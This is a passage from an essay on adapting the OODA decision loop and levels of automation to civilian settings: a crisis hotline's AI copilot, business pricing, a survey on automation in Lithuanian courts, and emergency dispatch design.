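In interviews, counsellors also said the copilot picked up details they had missed. One had overlooked the absence of a client's husband, and noticing it changed the counsellor's whole view of the case. Another said that the copilot "gives a moment to think", so the time saved on writing was useful for thinking rather than for replying faster.

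Counsellors' edits suggest that the AI copilot's drafts often moved too fast. Over seven months, counsellors substantially edited 27,778 of the 94,209 messages in the study. They removed a question in 55 percent of these edits and an expression of empathy in 33 percent. Some removed early questions to build trust and let clients guide the conversation, and some complained that the copilot suggested coping strategies too soon. The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the edits into categories and the researchers checked only a sample.

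The goal may also change partway through. A client may start by writing about an exam and later mention thoughts of suicide. The counsellor then has to stop helping with revision plans and find out whether the client is in immediate danger. Bryant's model, which allows the goal to change, fits this better than the four OODA steps do. Counsellors disagreed about the copilot's value in such cases. Twenty percent named suicide and self-harm as the area where it helped most, and 14 percent as the area where it helped least. One said that in high-risk cases it was better to write the reply than to wait for the copilot's draft.

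Pham and colleagues argue that clients who choose a human counsellor are owed someone who is engaged, competent and present. They cite earlier research at the same hotline in which 21.5 percent of clients who suspected they were talking to an AI said they preferred a human. If a counsellor keeps approving AI drafts without much thought, clients who chose a human may receive well-written messages but not the human attention they asked for. A hotline could tell clients how counsellors use AI and let them choose a conversation without it. Some clients might still prefer a faster reply to a wholly human one, especially if the wait for a human is long.

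Pham and colleagues did not measure whether clients felt better or were safer, so the counsellors' approval can't show that the copilot improved care. They do cite earlier work at the hotline in which the copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures. More than half of the counsellors interviewed also worried about losing skills. One was concerned about later having to take phone calls, when there would be no draft to rely on.

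### Companies with competitors

Business might seem a better fit for the OODA loop because a company's competitors do react. Two online shops that let software change their prices could face the same choice as the military staffs in the table. Each might gain by skipping its review of the new prices, but both would lose if their software started a price war.

*Applying The OODA Loop to Strategic Decision-Making in Business* describes the loop's transfer to business strategy as underdeveloped and proposes an "OODA Canvas" for managers. The researchers validated the canvas with senior military and consulting experts. The experts' support suggests that the canvas makes sense to people with relevant experience, but it does not show that companies using it make better decisions.

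Business decisions also affect people who are not competitors. In many countries, the law requires managers to consult the staff before closing a factory. This slows the decision, but the staff may know of a problem or an alternative that the managers have missed. In a model that treats every delay as an advantage for a competitor, the consultation would appear only as a disadvantage.

### Fairness in court

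In a court, people may object to how software contributes to a verdict even if it saves time. For *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) surveyed 269 people in Lithuania, including lawyers and people with no court experience. They divided a judge's work into the four stages of automation and drew on the NASA engineers' scale for the OODA loop. For each stage, respondents chose the level of automation, from none to full, that they thought would best ensure a fair verdict.

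| Stage | What the judge does | Respondents' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finds laws, earlier cases and arguments | Intermediate level most common (40%) |
| Analysing information | Interprets the material | Low level most common |
| Selecting a decision | Compares possible outcomes | Low level most common |
| Carrying out the decision | Writes and issues the verdict | Low level most common; legal professionals wanted even less automation than others |

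At the intermediate level for acquiring information, the computer gathers material, filters it, and highlights what is relevant, but the judge can still see the material. Only 17 to 21 percent of respondents chose an intermediate level for each of the other stages. The average level respondents chose for those stages was about half a point lower on the five-point scale than for acquiring information.

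Barysė and Sarel suggest that people may be used to search engines, or may expect a biased judge to collect only evidence that supports an early opinion. They also suggest that lawyers may oppose automated verdicts partly to protect their income. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The survey also does not show how much speed people would give up for fairness, because respondents did not have to choose between the two. Someone who has waited three years for a verdict might accept more automation than someone answering a general question online. The respondents were not a representative sample, and Lithuanian judges did not use AI directly at the time.

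Still, the results are a reason not to copy a design from one field to another. The Lithuanian respondents were about as wary of automated analysis as of automated decisions, so a design that automates much of the analysis, as the emergency-line one does, might not be acceptable in court. A patient in cardiac arrest mainly needs someone to recognise the arrest in time, but a litigant may want to know that a judge has understood the case.

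### What carries over

The stage-by-stage analysis still works without an opponent, so a designer can use it for a dispatcher or a judge as well as for a missile crew. For civilian work, each stage also raises questions that a model of two competing pilots leaves out:

| Stage | Question to add | On the kitchen call |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Who else has part of the information? | The caller can see her husband's chest, and the dispatcher can't |
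| Analysing information | What would show that the current goal is wrong? | He starts to breathe normally or pushes her hands away |
| Selecting a decision | Is waiting an option, and whose consent is needed? | Waiting is dangerous, and he can't give or refuse consent |
| Carrying out the action | Who can stop it, and who is responsible if it does harm? | The caller can stop; the dispatch centre has to settle responsibility beforehand |

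Boyd's idea that an action tests a decision also applies to civilian work, since the dispatcher's instruction is a test whether or not anyone is trying to mislead the dispatcher. His emphasis on orientation applies too, although designers in any field can lose sight of it when software identifies a pattern faster than a person can. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that military AI has effectively automated the recognition step in Gary Klein's model of expert decisions.

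In Klein's model, people who recognize a situation also form expectations about what will happen next, and a mismatch with those expectations can serve as a warning, as it did for a fire officer in a burning house. A tool that shows only the label "cardiac arrest" gives a new dispatcher no such warning. It could also show what to expect next, for example that the patient's gasps will probably become less frequent. If the caller then says that the patient is breathing steadily and trying to speak, the dispatcher has a reason to doubt the label.

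Civilian work also needs different measures of success. A fighter pilot can reasonably judge a tool by whether it helps them decide faster than an opponent. A dispatch centre should measure how many patients receive the right instructions in time, and a crisis hotline should measure whether its clients are safer and feel heard.
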